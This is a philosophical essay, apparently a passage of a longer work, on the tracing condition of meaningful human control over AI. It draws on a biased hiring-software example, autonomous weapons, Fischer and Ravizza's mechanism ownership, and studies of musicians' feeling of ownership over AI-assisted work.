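# Psychological ownership and the tracing condition of meaningful human control in AI-assisted decisions

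## Meaningful human control and the tracing condition

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an automated system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from arguments about autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and hiring software. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical theory with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. The tracing condition requires someone to understand both the system and their own position well enough to answer for the system's effects.

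A hiring decision shows why the tracing condition is needed. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes Herbert, a human-resources executive with the final say over whom his company hires. In a version Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, Herbert rejects an applicant named April because an AI system recommended it. The recommendation came from the system's bias against Black women. Herbert could not detect this because the system gives no reasons, and he had good grounds for thinking the system sound because it is an accredited product. Suppose April complains, and Herbert, who signed the rejection, says, "This is my decision."

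In one sense he is plainly right, because the company gave him the authority and he could have ignored the recommendation. It is less clear whether he is right in the sense that matters for responsibility. Kozlovski considers what we might mean by calling Herbert responsible for the discrimination. Herbert is a poor target for blame because he could not have known that he was discriminating. He can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the system made it, so Kozlovski compares him to a messenger who delivers the system's verdict. The rejection also does not express any racist commitment of his own. Herbert's authority and signature are therefore not enough for his words to settle who is responsible for what happened to April.

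### The responsibility gap

If Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination, perhaps nobody is. A responsibility gap occurs when harm is caused through an automated system and no person can fairly be held responsible for that harm. Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*, which concerns machines that learn. Ordinarily, according to Matthias, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. This is fair because the manual tells operators what to expect and so puts them in control.

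When a machine learns, it is harder to hold its operator or programmer responsible for what it does. In one of Matthias's examples, a vehicle on Mars stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses that record to steer. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

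Herbert's problem, however, is that he cannot see why the system recommends what it does, and this does not depend on the system learning after delivery. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, extended the idea of a responsibility gap to cases like his. They point out that gaps also arise with systems that do not learn, and even in bureaucracies and corporations, where so many people contribute to an outcome that each may have a good excuse. They classify Matthias's gap as a gap in blame. They also identify gaps in explanation, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI, or a public agency cannot give a citizen the reasons for a decision. Finally, they describe a gap in what they call active responsibility, which arises when the people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duty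 to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. This gap can exist before anything has gone wrong, and it depends partly on how people see their own role.

### Why a human "in the loop" was too little

In warfare, the worry was that a weapon might strike the wrong target and nobody would be accountable. The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal controls on weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this ruled out very little, since a human sets some of the mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. It called for human control over each individual attack: the people who plan and launch the attack should have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely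 effects; an operator should start the attack by a positive action; and those responsible should be accountable for the outcome.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, explained the word "meaningful" by describing a case it excludes, in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on. The person has no information about the target or the consequences. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to United Nations talks, based the concept on two premises. One is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The other, similar to Horowitz and Scharre's point, is that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, without awareness, is not control in a substantive sense. *Autonomous weapons*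 (2026), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses the same term, calling on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

The button example is easy to overextend, because a person can rely on a machine for information and still be in control. Horowitz and Scharre also describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, but they count the pilot as in control because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire. Herbert falls somewhere between the pilot and the person at the button. Interviewing and ranking candidates is his job, and he presumably does it with some skill, but on the one point that made this decision discriminatory, he had as little to go on as the person at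 the button, who had only the light bulb.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. A person can influence part of a process but not its morally weightier parts, or can have too little information or too few options. They also made the stronger claim that even a person whose intentional act contributes substantially to causing an outcome may not have meaningful control if they cannot respond appropriately in the circumstances or are not in a position to understand what the system can really do. This is directly relevant to Herbert, whose intentional act turned April down.

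### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosophy of free will to explain what is missing in such cases. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have guidance control over it. They must act from a mechanism, meaning a process of deciding, that responds to reasons. If there were strong reasons to act differently, the mechanism would lead them to do so in a wide enough range of circumstances. A severe agoraphobic who sees every reason to step outside and help a stranger, but cannot do it, lacks such a mechanism. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which brainwashing and subliminal persuasion prevent.

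This second part of guidance control is mechanism ownership, and philosophers dispute exactly what it involves. In outline, people own the mechanism once they have taken responsibility for it. This means they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them for those effects, and they hold both views on appropriate evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this way, and cannot blame the coin, because they knew it would land at random and relied on it anyway.

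Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed counting an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. Each half of guidance control then becomes a condition on people and machines together.

The tracking condition, which developed from the idea of responsiveness to reasons, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses the comparison of a thermometer, whose mercury follows the temperature and ignores the humidity. A system can appear to track the right thing when it does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but relied on the snow in the background. The hiring system has a comparable fault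 because it responds to race and sex when the relevant reasons concern fitness for the job. Tracking does not guarantee good conduct. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the system tracks the commander's own bad reasons, and the commander is culpable because the attack was under control.

Mechanism ownership became the tracing condition. A system satisfies it when at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system meets both of these sub-conditions:

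- (a) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, the capabilities of the system and the possible effects of its use in the world;
- (b) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, that the system's effects, together with their own role, can give other people legitimate grounds for reacting morally to them, for instance with blame.

Condition (a) requires only that operators be "in a position to understand", so one who never read the documentation can still meet it and is not excused by carelessness. Herbert has a better excuse, because no amount of care on the day would have shown him the bias in an opaque system. "Legitimate" means that (b) concerns reactions others would be entitled to have, so a vague expectation of trouble is not enough. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of appropriate evidence has no separate clause here, but the word "understand" partly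 covers it, since nobody can understand a capability that the system does not have. Depending on the setting, (a) may require familiarity with the system's usual behaviour or an expert's grasp of its inner logic. Kozlovski notes that the account is deliberately vague about this.

### Following responsibility back

The term "tracing" predates the theory of meaningful human control. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too incapacitated at that moment to meet any ordinary condition for responsibility. We still hold the driver responsible because they chose to drink, knowing that they would drive later and could have an accident. Responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. Tracing can also clear a driver. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea or tampered with the brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person.

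In the basic case, everything that matters happens within one person's life. With automated systems, responsibility usually has to be traced through several people, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate with the example of a pilot. Modern airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that steers them away from aircraft that come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency the pilot should defer to it by default, but can override it, for example when the pilot of the other aircraft has obviously overridden theirs. Suppose the system prevents a pilot from making the manoeuvre that would avoid a collision. In the last seconds the pilot can do nothing. But pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether their working environment will let them do what they ought to do, or to have others check it for them. A pilot who could have done this but didn't is responsible because of that earlier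 failure, much as a drunk driver is responsible because of the drinking.

Pilots cannot check everything themselves, so they must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Where the pilot is not at fault, responsibility may lie with designers who did not properly understand the system, or with others who neglected their part in building and maintaining it. Designers also have a duty not to make checking impossible or unduly difficult for the people who must later do it.

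In Herbert's case, then, his sincerity matters less than whether he could have examined the system before he came to depend on it. If he could not, and it was reasonable to rely on the accreditation, tracing leads away from him and towards those who built, accredited or bought the system.

### One qualifying person, who need not be the signatory

A system can therefore satisfy the tracing condition through someone who had no part in the particular decision. An analyst at Herbert's company might have tested the hiring software before purchase, known how it treated different groups of applicants, and known that others could rightly blame her for approving it. Tracing would then hold through her, even if she never saw April's file and regardless of what Herbert understood. A recent restatement, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), keeps this feature by requiring at least one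 human "in the design or operation chain". It also argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make both conditions demanding in ways the original account did not foresee.

Some critics in the weapons debate, including Peter Asaro, insisted that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagreed in principle, because control in the morally relevant sense need not be close in space or time, but they doubted that commanders could in practice understand the weapons well enough. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) defends a still more permissive view. It argues that a system with no person in or on the loop can remain under meaningful human control because it can extend the will of those who deploy it.

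One person must meet both halves of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will take responsibility. The commanders know that the decision to use it is theirs, but they overestimate what it can do because they lack training. Together, these people have all the necessary understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap because no single person has all of it. Herbert's case could easily be like this if the developers knew their software's weaknesses but regarded its use as the employer's business. His saying "my decision" would then be evidence for (b) at most.

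The company also could not close the gap by naming him as the responsible person. Kozlovski makes this point about the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible after the fact would not have achieved tracing. The person also needs training for the role and a system that makes it feasible to act on the responsibility.

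Herbert may have been reporting how the decision feels to him. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". A person can have this feeling regardless of who legally owns the thing or how much they contributed to it. It differs from mechanism ownership, which concerns the process by which someone decides and whether they have taken responsibility for that process.

The two are nonetheless easy to confuse, especially where AI helps to make something with an author's name on it. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), which deals with AI-assisted research in ethics, takes tracing to depend on whether the person directing the AI understood what it produced and endorses it "as their own intellectual contribution". On that reading, a sincere "this is mine" nearly satisfies the endorsement requirement. It is less clear what the feeling contributes on the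 2018 wording, because neither (a) nor (b) mentions it. A musician who calls a song made with an AI tool "mine" may be describing the feeling accurately, and so may Herbert. The question is whether having that feeling shows that they understand, or could understand, both what the system does and that others may hold them answerable for its effects, as the tracing condition requires.

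## Whether tracing requires a person to feel ownership

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived the tracing condition from Fischer and Ravizza's concept of mechanism ownership. Very little of that concept concerns how people feel about what they produce. If owning a mechanism meant feeling that its products are "mine", Herbert's "This is my decision" would be strong evidence that he satisfies the condition.

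### How a person comes to own a way of deciding

People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which largely means acquiring certain beliefs. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006) describes this as part of a moral education. Children learn that their choices change what happens around them, and that other people may fairly respond to those choices with what the philosopher Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and respect. Someone who has learned both owns ordinary deliberation and does not have to take responsibility again for each decision it produces.

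Fischer quotes three requirements from the book he and Ravizza published in 1998. They concern efficacy, answerability and evidence:

- efficacy: people must see themselves as the source of their behaviour, in the sense that their choices and actions make a difference in the world;
- answerability: they must accept that they are fair targets of the reactive attitudes because of how they use this power;
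- evidence: they must hold both of these views of themselves on appropriate evidence.

The evidence requirement rules out beliefs that a person holds without good reason, however sincerely, but a person can feel that a song or a shortlist is "mine" without meeting that requirement.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's coin toss example shows how a person can own the mechanism without feeling ownership. A manager who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good applicants may feel no attachment to the result, and may even say that the coin chose, but she still has to answer for the result.

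A person can also feel ownership of an attitude without being responsible for acting on it. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) describes Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants new preferences in her that leave her firmly opposed to it. These preferences are responsive to reasons, in that Mary would support abortion again if she came to recognise good reasons to. She presumably experiences her opposition as her own conviction. Fischer and Ravizza's intuition is that she is nonetheless not responsible for acting on it, since she has not yet taken responsibility for the mechanism the surgeon gave her.

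In Fischer and Ravizza's other example, scientists implant a strong desire for violence in Judith, a peaceful woman, and she attacks a friend. She could have resisted the desire if, for example, the survival of the earth had depended on it. The philosopher Michael Bratman therefore thought her culpable, which Fischer and Ravizza considered too severe. They allow that Mary and Judith could each become responsible later. In a similar case of Bratman's, they suggest that this might involve finding out about the surgery and accepting its results. The person would then know where the mechanism came from, but their preferences, and their sense that those preferences are their own, could stay the same.

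According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer accepts that a man can be responsible for his conduct even if someone deliberately determined it by setting up the beginning of his life in a certain way. Fischer denies that the man is responsible if someone manipulates him directly at the time, and he uses mechanism ownership to explain the difference. Introspection would not settle such cases, because the man might be unable to tell which had happened to him.

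Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of what counts as a new mechanism and rely on intuitive ways of telling mechanisms apart. They do not require people to know everything about a mechanism's inner workings or the causal origins of its inputs. A manager who took responsibility for her own judgment years ago might start to rank applicants with AI software. She already owns the process if the software is just another source of information for the same mechanism, but if her judgment and the software together form a new mechanism, she still has to take responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count automated systems as part of the mechanism, which suggests that it is new. If so, their condition (a), on understanding the system's capabilities and effects, describes what she would have to learn.

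### Three readings of the tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven changed Fischer and Ravizza's requirements, and they describe what tracing requires in several ways. Their formal definition supports the view that tracing requires a capacity, because it only requires someone to be "in the position to understand" the system and their own answerability. Kozlovski quotes a 2020 version by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that likewise concerns whether a person "has the capacity to" understand what the system can do while appreciating their responsibility for it.

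An endorsement reading fits the sentences just before and after the definition. In the first, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain ownership as a requirement to "properly understand and endorse" the mechanism that leads to one's action. In the second, they write that a system is outside meaningful human control unless its actions can be traced to some person's "understanding and endorsing".

Their discussion of military commanders supports reading tracing as a requirement of awareness. They warn that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders lack training and experience with it and so "do not perceive the ownership of these actions." *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) similarly restates tracing as requiring someone who is "adequately aware" of their controlling role and their responsibility.

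The choice of reading can decide a case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap in the example of the programmers who know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will take responsibility. On the capacity reading, it is hard to see why there is a gap. The programmers understand the weapon, and with a moment's thought they would have realized that others might blame them for what it does. They seem to satisfy both (a) and (b), so tracing should hold through them. To get a gap, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who can appreciate the machine's limits while being "aware that the machine's behavior will be attributed to them", which makes (a) a capacity requirement and (b) an awareness requirement. The formal wording could still produce a gap if the army had misled the programmers about their role, but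 the example mentions only an assumption of their own.

The inconsistency probably arises because tracing serves two purposes. One is to find out, after harm has occurred, whom others may fairly blame. The capacity reading suits this purpose, because under the awareness reading people could excuse themselves by not paying attention. The other purpose, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist on, is to have people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent bad outcomes. Someone who could have realised that they were responsible, but never did, will not take those steps. It therefore seems reasonable to use the capacity reading to judge a decision already made, and the awareness reading to judge whether an organisation has set up a system well.

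### Why the feeling is not enough

Whichever reading we choose, a person can feel that an output is theirs and still fail the condition. This is clearest on the capacity reading. Suppose Herbert spent weeks on the interviews and feels very strongly that the choice of candidate was his. He still could not have detected the software's bias against Black women, and feeling more strongly would not have helped him detect it.

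The endorsement reading looks more promising, because people who call something "mine" often mean that they stand behind it. However, tracing on this reading requires a person to understand and endorse the mechanism, and a manager can be proud of a shortlist while having no opinion about the process that ranked the names. Mary's case shows that even wholehearted endorsement can have the wrong history. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include strong nudging and strong entrapment among the influences that can prevent a mechanism from being one's own, so the influence need not be as unusual as brain surgery. If a vendor designs an interface so that users nearly always accept its suggestion and then feel that they chose it, the vendor has partly produced their sense of ownership.

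The feeling of ownership is most likely to matter for tracing on the awareness reading. If to "perceive the ownership" of an action is simply to feel that the action is one's own, the feeling might satisfy (b). But awareness has to be adequate, and a feeling can rest on poor evidence. In memory experiments, for instance, people sometimes claim other people's ideas as their own. The feeling would not help satisfy (a), since the commanders who overestimate their weapon still know that the decision to use it is theirs.

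Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracking with a test that is also useful for evidence of this kind. They take it from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if they would not believe it were it false. In their example, a tennis fan watches Federer serve for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. Federer does win. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same players, so the fan would have reached the same conclusion if Federer had lost. A similar test applies to feelings of ownership. If Herbert would still feel that the rejection was his had he merely passed on the software's verdict, then his feeling is almost no evidence of what he contributed or understood.

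### Whether the feeling is necessary

On the capacity reading, tracing does not require a person to feel ownership, even as one condition among several. A commander who was in a position to understand a weapon and his own role is answerable for a strike even if it never felt like his.

The endorsement reading requires an attitude towards the process. The analyst who tested and approved the hiring software at Herbert's company can understand it well and endorse its use without feeling ownership of any particular rejection. She will never have heard of most of the people it rejects. For any system that makes many decisions, requiring a person to feel ownership of each output would exclude the people who are often best placed to answer for the system as a whole.

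On the awareness reading, the answer depends on what "perceive" means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain in the same passage that commanders "should realize that they are responsible for what the system does", and someone can realise this without any particular feeling. A commander may know that she will have to answer for a strike while feeling that the machine carried it out. If perceiving ownership does mean having a feeling, the necessary feeling would be one of being responsible, which differs from the feeling that something is "mine". A musician may feel that a song is theirs without having considered whether anyone could blame them for it.

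It can still be worth investigating why people don't feel ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the concern that people who depend on computers for decisions come to feel less responsible for the consequences. If the staff who operate a system all say its decisions have nothing to do with them, they may also believe that nobody will hold them to account, and the organisation should find out whether they believe this.

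### Escaping responsibility by not seeing oneself as responsible

Any version of tracing that requires people to see themselves as answerable faces an objection that philosophers had already raised against Fischer and Ravizza. If people are responsible only when they see themselves as responsible, they could escape responsibility by not seeing themselves that way. Andrew Eshleman criticised this part of their theory in his 2001 article *Being is Not Believing*, arguing that people can be responsible for what they do without believing that they are.

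Alfred Mele illustrates the problem with the example of Phil, a philosopher who becomes convinced that moral responsibility is only a useful myth. Phil still cares about other people's welfare and acts on that concern. By ordinary standards he is as responsible as anyone else. But he no longer thinks he is a fair target of resentment or respect, so he fails the answerability requirement, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that he is not responsible for what he does.

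Fischer and Ravizza at first accepted this result. They argued that the reactive attitudes respond to a quality in behaviour they called self-engagement. An addict lacks it if he gives in because he knows his urge is irresistible, as does a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. Both are passive about what happens next. They said Phil is passive in a related way, because he does not see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. They admitted that this subjective element was among the most contentious parts of their view and that they had no decisive argument for it.

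The comparison is not very convincing. The addict and the sailor are right to think that their decisions will make no difference, while Phil's decisions are as effective as anyone's. Fischer later made the same distinction, saying that the addict and the sailor fail the efficacy requirement but Phil fails only the answerability requirement. He was unsure what to say about Phil, but he was willing to drop the answerability requirement and keep the other two, and he thought that this would also meet Eshleman's criticisms. However, "taking responsibility" then becomes a technical term that departs from the ordinary meaning, because someone could take responsibility in this sense without accepting that anyone may hold them responsible.

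A defender of the original theory can also reply that tracing covers people who adopt the attitude on purpose. Fischer and Ravizza say they would use tracing for someone who is responsible for having become addicted. They could do the same for a commander who trains himself to think of every strike as the machine's doing. He already owned the mechanism through which he decided to do this, so his responsibility would trace back to that decision. This reply does not help with Phil, who reached his view by honest reflection.

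Fischer's concession is awkward for the tracing condition because (b) comes from the answerability requirement. If responsibility does not depend on that requirement, citing the theory behind (b) is not enough to justify it. (b) can still be justified as a way to prevent harm, since people who expect to answer for a system are more likely to look after it. On the capacity reading, Eshleman's objection has little force, because someone who was in a position to understand that others could blame them does not escape responsibility by failing to think about it.

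On the awareness reading, the objection needs a different answer, which is that tracing is a condition for meaningful human control, not for blame. If a commander dismisses a strike as none of his business, and nobody else is aware of being answerable for it, the weapon was not under meaningful human control when he used it. He may still be to blame, because he may be one of the people who put the weapon into use in those circumstances.

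### Tracing back in time

Tracing raises a separate dispute about how much a person must have foreseen. Philosophers usually hold that responsibility requires both control and knowledge (*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). Tracing works for drunk drivers because, when they chose to drink, they controlled that choice and could foresee what it might lead to. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argued that in many other cases that seem to call for tracing, the person could not reasonably have foreseen the outcome at any suitable earlier time. If so, we must give up tracing, revise our view of what knowledge responsibility requires, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

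The best known of his cases is Jeff the Jerk, which Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) quote at length in *The Truth about Tracing*. At fifteen, Jeff notices that jerks seem to have more success with girls, so he sets out to become one and succeeds completely. Years later, as a middle manager, he has to lay off a group of long-serving employees, and he does it rudely and without a thought. Jeff seems responsible for how he treated them. If rudeness has become so natural to him that he cannot help it, his responsibility has to trace back to the decision he made at fifteen. But no fifteen-year-old could foresee that he would one day lay people off.

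Fischer and Tognazzini reply that a case counts against tracing only if the person is responsible, lacked control at the time, and had no earlier point at which they had control and could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. They argue that none of Vargas's cases meets all three conditions. They doubt that Jeff lacks control, since we generally assume that jerks could behave better. Even if he lacks it, they think he needed to foresee only that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. People who get drunk also don't know in advance exactly what they will do.

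Fischer and Tognazzini deal with the other cases in similar ways. Britney accepts a marriage proposal because an earlier, disastrous marriage left her with a powerful disposition to do so. Either she could not resist it, in which case she is not responsible, or she could, in which case she had control and there is nothing to trace. Ruben comes home from a football match after a few beers, throws his small niece into the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. He could have known that he might drop her, though not that he would this time. Paulina freezes in fear when an alligator approaches her son in a Florida park. They do not think she is responsible, but if she is, it is because she did not bother to find out about the local wildlife before she took him there.

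The replies to Jeff's and Paulina's cases also matter for people who adopt AI systems. Condition (a) requires an understanding of the "possible effects" of a system's use but leaves open how specific that understanding must be. Nobody at Herbert's company could have foreseen that the software would reject April in particular, but someone might well have foreseen that an opaque hiring tool could treat some group of applicants unfairly. If it is enough that this broader outcome was foreseeable, whoever bought the tool without asking about it resembles Paulina, assuming she was negligent. Herbert has a better defence, because the accreditation gave him reason to think that even the broader outcome was unlikely.

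Philosophers still disagree about how far this kind of reply works. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, offers two strategies for answering Vargas and concludes that a closer look at the knowledge requirement makes tracing much less problematic. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, allows that redescribing what people did may have some success, but is more doubtful. Matt King has argued that we do not need tracing at all, because negligence or recklessness can fully explain why the person is responsible. Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, replies to King and another critic, Andrew Khoury. King's proposal would change how someone judging a real case explains the person's responsibility, but they would still have to find out what the person did, and could have known, before the harm occurred.

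### Two ideas under one name

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition "may be characterized in terms of" tracing, then turn to the drunk driver. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, however, these are separate ideas. Ownership is part of control, because people act freely when their action comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Fischer and Tognazzini bring in tracing only when someone lacked control at the time of the action. Tracing can make people responsible even though their mechanism was not responding to reasons, as with the drunk driver, whereas a failure of ownership can excuse people even though their mechanism was responding to reasons, as with Mary.

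The 2018 account merges tracing with mechanism ownership, with some justification, because both concern a person's history. When Bratman questioned whether tracing cases show that responsibility depends on the past, Fischer and Ravizza replied that the cases at least make this plausible, and they used manipulation cases to support the same conclusion. The merged condition requires a person to understand the system's possible effects, which resembles the foresight that Vargas was concerned with, and to understand their own answerability, which comes from mechanism ownership.

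But the formal definition does not specify when the person must have this understanding. Suppose Herbert studies the hiring software only after April complains, and learns how it treats Black women and that others may blame him. Read literally, the definition seems to be satisfied through him, since he used the system and now has the required understanding. The drunk driver case shows why this cannot be right. Tracing depends on what people knew, or could have found out, while they could still do something about it. For the same reason, Herbert's feeling that the decision was his is not enough if it developed only after he had made it.

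Mechanism ownership matters even when the timing is right. Suppose the analyst at Herbert's company examined the software before the purchase and knew that others could blame her for approving it, but the vendor had given her falsified test results. She believed she understood the product, and she could have rejected it. Even if she feels strongly that the approval was her own decision, she based it on bad evidence through no fault of her own, so responsibility traces back to the vendor.

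## What musicians say about owning work made with tools

The tracing condition does not require anyone to feel ownership, but the feeling could be evidence that a person shaped an output and knows it well. The strength of that evidence depends on what makes people feel that something is theirs. Several researchers have asked musicians who work with AI tools about this feeling. The musicians usually gave reasons for their answers, so we can compare the feeling with what they say they did.

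### Where the feeling comes from

The best-known theory of psychological ownership comes from research on organisations by Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks. Their 2003 definition, which Polimetla, Gero and Glassman quote in *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*, also covers the feeling that only a piece of something is one's own. That something, which they call the target, can be an idea or a song as well as an object. According to the summary by Tong (2026), in *Beyond prompt engineering*, the feeling develops in three ways:

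- control: people can influence the target and shape how it develops;
- intimate knowledge: they become familiar with it through continued contact;
- investment of self: they put time, effort, emotion or thought into it.

All three give some reason to expect that people who feel ownership have contributed. Someone who shaped a song, knows every bar of it and spent a month on it probably did a lot of the work. But people can also know a song intimately from listening to it many times, and they can put a lot of effort into changes that make little difference. The theory also concerns knowledge of the song, whereas the tracing condition concerns knowledge of the system. A guitarist might know a melody by heart without knowing why the software suggested it.

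Questionnaires usually measure the feeling of ownership without measuring what the person contributed. Tong adapted a scale written for employees for use with students who compose music with AI. Students rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is about whether they would count the music's success as their own, and another reads "I feel a strong personal connection to this music," but neither is about what the student did.

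Some of the ten statements concern accountability, which is closer to what tracing requires. Tong tested whether the answers about identity, belonging and accountability formed three separate factors. They did, but a model that treated all ten statements as measuring one feeling fitted almost as well, so Tong used a single score. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether a student expects to answer for the music or is only attached to it.

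Other researchers mean different things by ownership. Polimetla and colleagues found that some ask to whom a text should belong, some measure pride or control, and some leave participants to decide what the word means. They propose nine separate questions instead, in three groups:

- person: how far the product embodies the creator's values, personality and identity; how often the creator thinks about it; and how much recognition it brings from other people;
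- process: how much control the creator had over creative decisions, how intentional those decisions were, and how much effort the work took;
- system: how closely the creator worked with the product physically, how closely they worked with it conceptually, and how independent they were.

The questions about process and system bear on contribution, but the answers to the first group of questions can change without the contribution changing. For example, a filmmaker in the study said that the more people recognise your work, "the more you feel that it's yours". Recognition mostly comes after the work is finished, too late to affect who made it.

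Polimetla and colleagues tried the framework on 21 creative professionals, two of them musicians. Each described one project that felt strongly theirs and one that did not, first in their own words and then by answering the nine questions. In their own words, they talked most about control (between a quarter and a third of their comments) and seldom mentioned effort. This challenges Tong's explanation of ownership in AI-assisted composition, which leaves out control because the system generates most of the initial material. If people care most about control, beginners who have little of it may be reporting a different feeling from the one professionals describe.

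### Supplying the first material

Musicians often say that a piece is theirs because it began with something they wrote. In *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design*, Krol, Llano Rodriguez and Loor Paredes (2025) developed a tool with 13 musicians (their tables list 14). In a first workshop, five musicians composed short pieces from prompt cards, such as one about coming home to an excited puppy. They worked either with another musician or with an AI system that reharmonised what they played. They enjoyed sharing decisions with a person but did not want to share them with a machine, and one called the creative process "our possession". They wanted AI to help them vary music they had already written.

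With the tool that Krol and colleagues built after a second workshop, a musician uploads a phrase as a MIDI file, which stores notes as data rather than sound. The software hides some properties of some notes, such as their pitch or duration, and a model predicts new values for them. The more notes the musician lets it alter, the more the result differs from the original. Six musicians tried it in their own studios and homes for two weeks. One said that little of what they made had come from the tool, but that it gave them "a cool idea that I turned into something".

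*Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (Krol, Llano and McCormack, 2025) describes a later, longer trial of an improved version called Rhapsody Refiner. Eight musicians each used it to compose a song over four weeks, kept a journal and gave an interview. They often said they had been in control of the process, but they disagreed about who owned the finished song. A hobbyist with a background in classical piano had no doubt that the song was their own, because everything in it came from a motif they had composed. An electronic producer assigned 10% of the ownership to the software and kept the rest, because it had only worked from something they gave it.

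The pianist's reason refers to an important contribution, because without the motif there would have been nothing to vary. But it is weak evidence of how much of the finished song came from the pianist. At the second workshop of the earlier study, where musicians used a different AI system, one said the system had suggested an idea they hadn't thought of at all, which then "became a big structural part of the piece". A composer could truthfully say that such a piece began with their own melody even if much of its structure came from the software.

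Supplying the original material is also not enough to make people feel they own the result. *MultiVerse* (Wang, Donahue and Lindlbauer, 2026) studies lyrics that an AI system rewrites for each listener, so that a song about leaving Detroit might become one about the listener's flight to a new job. Ten experienced songwriters each brought one of their songs and spent 20 minutes setting rules for how its words could change. They did this twice, once by writing a prompt and once with the MultiVerse program, which let them lock words, mark rhymes and choose which facts about a listener to use. Although they had written every word of the original lyrics, on a scale from 1 to 7 they rated "I felt the lyrics created were mine" only 2.9 on average with MultiVerse and 2.8 with the prompt.

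The interviews help explain these low ratings. One songwriter said they choose every word carefully, so even one changed word feels a little off. Another said the lyrics were quickly becoming "not my song", because the system used words they did not know. Rhapsody Refiner's users decided which of its suggestions went into their songs. The songwriters in this study could preview versions for imaginary listeners, but in real use the system would write new versions they might never see.

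The songwriters also disagreed about who owned the adapted lyrics. One, an AI engineer who already used AI to make music, claimed full ownership and regarded the system as a tool. Another divided ownership between "me (the artist), the listener, and the AI". Others mentioned the algorithm, its developer or the company behind it. One compared the lyrics to pictures in the style of Monet, saying that such pictures do not belong to Monet but that a living artist whose style is imitated should get credit and payment.

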